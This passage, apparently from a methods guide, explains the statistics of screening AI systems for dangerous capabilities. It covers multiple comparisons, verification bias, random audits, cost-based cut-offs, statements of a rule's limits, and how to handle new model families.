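If she had planned this one comparison, the result would be strong evidence. But suppose she also tried splitting the record by developer, model size, release date and six other features, and reported the split with the largest gap. The Bonferroni correction for ten tests multiplies the probability by ten, which gives 0.053, just above the usual 0.05 threshold. Her reason for suspecting elicitation makes the split more believable than an arbitrary one, but she still needs fresh data to confirm it.

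She will probably need many new cases. If the true rates were 0.9% and 12.5%, about 72 new cases per group would give her an 80% chance of detecting the difference. But the largest of ten gaps probably overstates the true gap. If the true rates were 2% and 8%, she would need more than 200 new cases per group for the same chance.

The record also doesn't show why the groups differ. The full test raised an alarm in 11% of systems tested with the same tools and 25% of the others, counting the 50 systems that the rule flagged. Some of the extra misses may therefore be due to a larger share of dangerous systems in the second group. She can check with little extra work by repeating the automated test on the five missed systems with the better tools. If their scores rise above 40, weak elicitation probably caused the misses.

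### Verification bias and random audits

The evaluator could calculate these rates only because her team ran the full test on every system. Developers usually run it only when the screening test has raised a concern, which leads to an error that medical researchers call verification bias. If doctors take biopsies only from patients with a suspicious scan, they never find the cancers that the scan missed, and the scan appears to detect nearly every case.

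The same happens in the example. The rule flagged 50 systems, and the full test raised an alarm in 24 of them. The full test also raised an alarm in 6 systems the rule had not flagged, so the rule caught 24 of 30, or 80%. If the team had run the full test only on flagged systems, it would have found only the 24 alarms and reported a detection rate of 100%.

Adding a few cleared systems that worried someone does not solve the problem. Suppose the team had also fully tested ten of these and found two alarms. The detection rate would appear to be 24 out of 26, or 92%, which is still too high. The same data would also make the screening test look worse than it is on another measure. The share of cleared systems with an alarm would appear to be 20%, five times the true figure, because the team chose the most worrying ones.

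OpenAI aims for tests with "high precision and high recall". Precision is the share of flagged models that have the dangerous capability, and a developer can estimate it by fully testing the flagged models. Recall is the share of dangerous models that the test flags, so estimating it also requires fully testing models that the test cleared. OpenAI's framework provides for periodic deep dives to validate the automated tests, but does not specify random selection of the models for them.

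Full testing tends to follow an alarm. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out critical hacking capabilities in a model called Astra, based on early results and expert assessments. OpenAI then ran more evaluations, and on 1 September its *Path to Astra* placed the model at the critical level. Those evaluations confirmed a warning, but when early results are falsely reassuring, a developer has less reason to look further, and the mistake may never be recorded.

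The remedy is to give the full test to a random share of the systems the rule clears. Suppose the evaluator screens 800 new systems the following year. The rule flags 200 and clears the other 600. The full test raises an alarm in 96 of the flagged systems. She audits a quarter of the cleared systems tested with the same tools and half of those tested with simpler tools, where she expects more misses. A random number generator picks the systems, so nobody can influence whether a particular one is audited.

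Each audited system represents cleared systems that had the same chance of selection. If she audits a quarter of a group, each alarm counts as four, and if she audits half, it counts as two.

| Cleared systems | Number | Audited | Alarms found | Weight | Estimated missed alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same tools | 440 | 110 | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| Simpler tools | 160 | 80 | 10 | 2 | 20 |
| All | 600 | 190 | 11 | | 24 |

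The estimated rate of missed alarms is 24 out of 600, or 4.0%. Without the weights, it would rise to 11 out of 190, or 5.8%, because she audited the riskier group more heavily. The estimated detection rate is 96 / (96 + 24), or 80%. A rough 95% interval for the number of missed alarms is 13 to 35, which gives a detection rate between 73% and 88%. The audit took 190 full tests instead of 600.

The audit also supplies the fresh data she needed. She had specified the split by tools before the audit began, so she can test it once, without correcting for multiple comparisons. If the tools made no difference, there would be only about a 0.1% chance of at least 10 of the 11 alarms coming from the second group.

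### Setting the cut-off by cost

A cut-off of 40 is not right or wrong in itself. Lowering it catches more dangerous systems but sends more harmless ones to the full test. If a missed alarm costs M and a needless full test costs T, the cost of a cut-off over a set of systems is

cost = M × (missed alarms) + T × (needless full tests)

For a single system with probability p of an alarm, skipping the full test has an expected cost of pM, and running it has an expected cost of (1 − p)T. The full test is worthwhile when

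p > T / (T + M)

T is mostly staff time and computing, but M is much harder to estimate. Anterola and colleagues suggest a starting point for misuse. For each type of attack, they multiply the number of attempts per year by the chance of success and the harm per success, then subtract the harm that would happen without AI. Suppose there are 20 attempts a year, a dangerous system raises their chance of success from 1% to 4%, and each success does $100 million of damage. Missing that system for a year then costs 20 × 0.03 × $100 million, or $60 million. If a full test costs $2 million, a missed alarm costs as much as 30 needless tests, so the full test is worthwhile when the chance of an alarm exceeds 1/31, or about 3.2%.

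To find the best cut-off for each group, the evaluator goes back to her original 200 evaluations and sorts them by score.

| Score on the cheap test | Same tools: systems | Alarms | Simpler tools: systems | Alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–19 | 60 | 0 | 15 | 0 |
| 20–39 | 50 | 1 | 25 | 5 |
| 40–59 | 20 | 4 | 9 | 4 |
| 60–100 | 15 | 11 | 6 | 5 |

With the same tools, a cut-off of 40 misses one alarm and sends 20 harmless systems to the full test. A needless test counts as 1 and a missed alarm as 30, so the total loss is 30 + 20 = 50. The same calculation gives the other losses.

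| Run the full test on | Cost with the same tools | Cost with simpler tools |
|---|---|---|
| All systems | 129 | 41 |
| Scores of 20 or more | 69 | 26 |
| Scores of 40 or more | 50 | 156 |
| Scores of 60 or more | 154 | 271 |

The best cut-off is 40 with the same tools and 20 with simpler ones, at a total cost of 76. The total would be 95 with the best single cut-off, 20, and 206 with a cut-off of 40 for both groups. The best cut-offs may differ because the simpler tools lower scores by about 20 points. With simpler tools, a system that scores 20–39 has a 20% chance of an alarm, the same as a system that scores 40–59 with the better tools.

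The cut-off also depends on how a developer releases the system. Anterola and colleagues multiply the expected harm by a factor that is 1 for access through a public interface, lower for restricted access and potentially higher if anyone can download the model. If open release tripled the harm, M would rise to 90, and the best cut-off with the same tools would fall from 40 to 20.

The table of costs makes the evidence for these cut-offs look stronger than it is. None of the 15 systems that scored below 20 with simpler tools raised an alarm, but the 95% upper limit on their alarm rate is 18%, above the break-even rate of 3.2%. Even for the 60 systems that scored below 20 with the same tools as the full test, the limit is 4.9%, and it would take 92 evaluations without an alarm to bring it below 3.2%. A cautious evaluator would therefore run the full test on any system whose cheap test used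 simpler tools. She could often avoid that expense by repeating the cheap test with the better tools.

The estimate of M may be a guess. Anterola and colleagues call their inputs for hacking illustrative, and they found too little evidence to set a numerical threshold for biological risk. An evaluator who cannot estimate M can still work out what a decision implies about it, because skipping the full test makes sense only if M/T is below (1 − p)/p. At a 12.5% chance of an alarm, a missed alarm must be less than 7 times as bad as a needless test. At 0.9%, the limit is 109 times, but at 5.0%, the upper end of the interval for the same tools, it is 19. A developer who believes that a missed alarm could lead to thousands of deaths would find it hard to defend any of these limits.

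### The written statement

The written rule should include its limits, because someone who reads only "models below 40 can skip the full test" will apply it to cases it was never tested on. Shintani (2026), in *AI to Learn 2.0*, proposes a statement of such limits for work produced with AI in education and research. It lists the intended use, the assumptions, the cases that are out of scope, the known limitations, and the warning signs that should make people stop and ask for human review. Shintani's scoring scheme gives little credit for a general disclaimer, because it is too vague to guide decisions. Full marks require evidence from tests designed to find failures.

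Adapted to the example, the statement could read as follows.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Rule | Skip the full test if the system scores below 40 on the cheap test. |
| Scope | Systems from the six model families in the record, offered through a public interface, with the same tools, prompts and computing budget in both tests |
| Exclusions | Systems given the cheap test with simpler tools, systems specially trained on biological data, and systems that anyone can download |
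| Error rate | 1 missed alarm in 110 random audits, or 0.9% (95% interval 0.02% to 5.0%) |
| Assumed costs | A missed alarm costs as much as 30 needless full tests. |
| Last check | 30 September 2026 |
| A new check is due | After six months, after a fourfold increase in effective computing, after a change in tools or form of release, or after four missed alarms in the next 110 audits |
| Until that check is complete | Run the full test on every system. |

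The exclusion for biological training and two of the triggers come from METR's template, which calls for a new evaluation every six months or when a model's training uses four times as much effective compute as the last one evaluated. Effective compute counts improvements in training methods as well as the amount of hardware. Six months may be too long at the recent pace of progress. If time horizons double every 3.6 months, they more than triple in that time.

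With the limit set at four missed alarms, chance alone will rarely trigger a check. If the true rate were still 0.9%, four or more misses in 110 audits would happen less than 2% of the time. Each missed alarm is still worth investigating, since it may reveal a kind of system that belongs under exclusions.

OpenAI has adopted part of this approach. When it accepts a model's remaining risk, it documents its reasons and any foreseeable conditions under which they may no longer hold. Barnett and Thiergart want outside experts to review such statements. They argue that a test result supports no conclusion beyond the test itself if the developer cannot justify its assumptions.

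### When a new model family arrives

The error rate in the statement describes the model families in the record. A family here means models built on the same base model with similar training. Developers often extend one model's clearance to others in its family. For example, under OpenAI's framework, a model derived from one that did not reach the High threshold normally needs no additional safety measures, unless there is reason to suspect a significant gain in capability. A new family has no such link to a tested model. If its models score higher than every earlier model, comparing them with those earlier models offers no reassurance either.

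The evaluator should therefore suspend the rule for the new family and run both tests on each of its systems, while continuing to use the rule for the old ones. This soon adds up to a lot of testing. Ten full tests without an alarm would give an upper limit of 26% on the new family's alarm rate. She would need 59 to bring the limit below 5%, and few families will have that many versions.

She can partly make up for this by checking how well the rule carried over between families in the past. Suppose the 150 cleared systems in her original record came from six families of 25 each, with 0, 0, 0, 1, 1 and 4 missed alarms. The overall rate is 4%, but the family rates range from 0% to 16%. To imitate meeting a new family, she can set aside one family at a time, choose the cut-off using the other five, and count the misses in the family left out. If the cut-off works for five families but fails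 badly for the sixth, she has no good reason to trust it on a new family.

Six families are also a small sample. If the seventh is no different in kind from the others, there is a 1 in 7 chance that the rule will have a higher miss rate on it than on any of the six. Lowering that chance to 1 in 20 would take 19 earlier families. Barnett and Thiergart doubt that developers will have time to build such a track record, because a dangerous model may arrive within a few generations. New families tend to be more capable than old ones and may gain more from better tools, so the real chance for the seventh is probably higher than 1 in 7.
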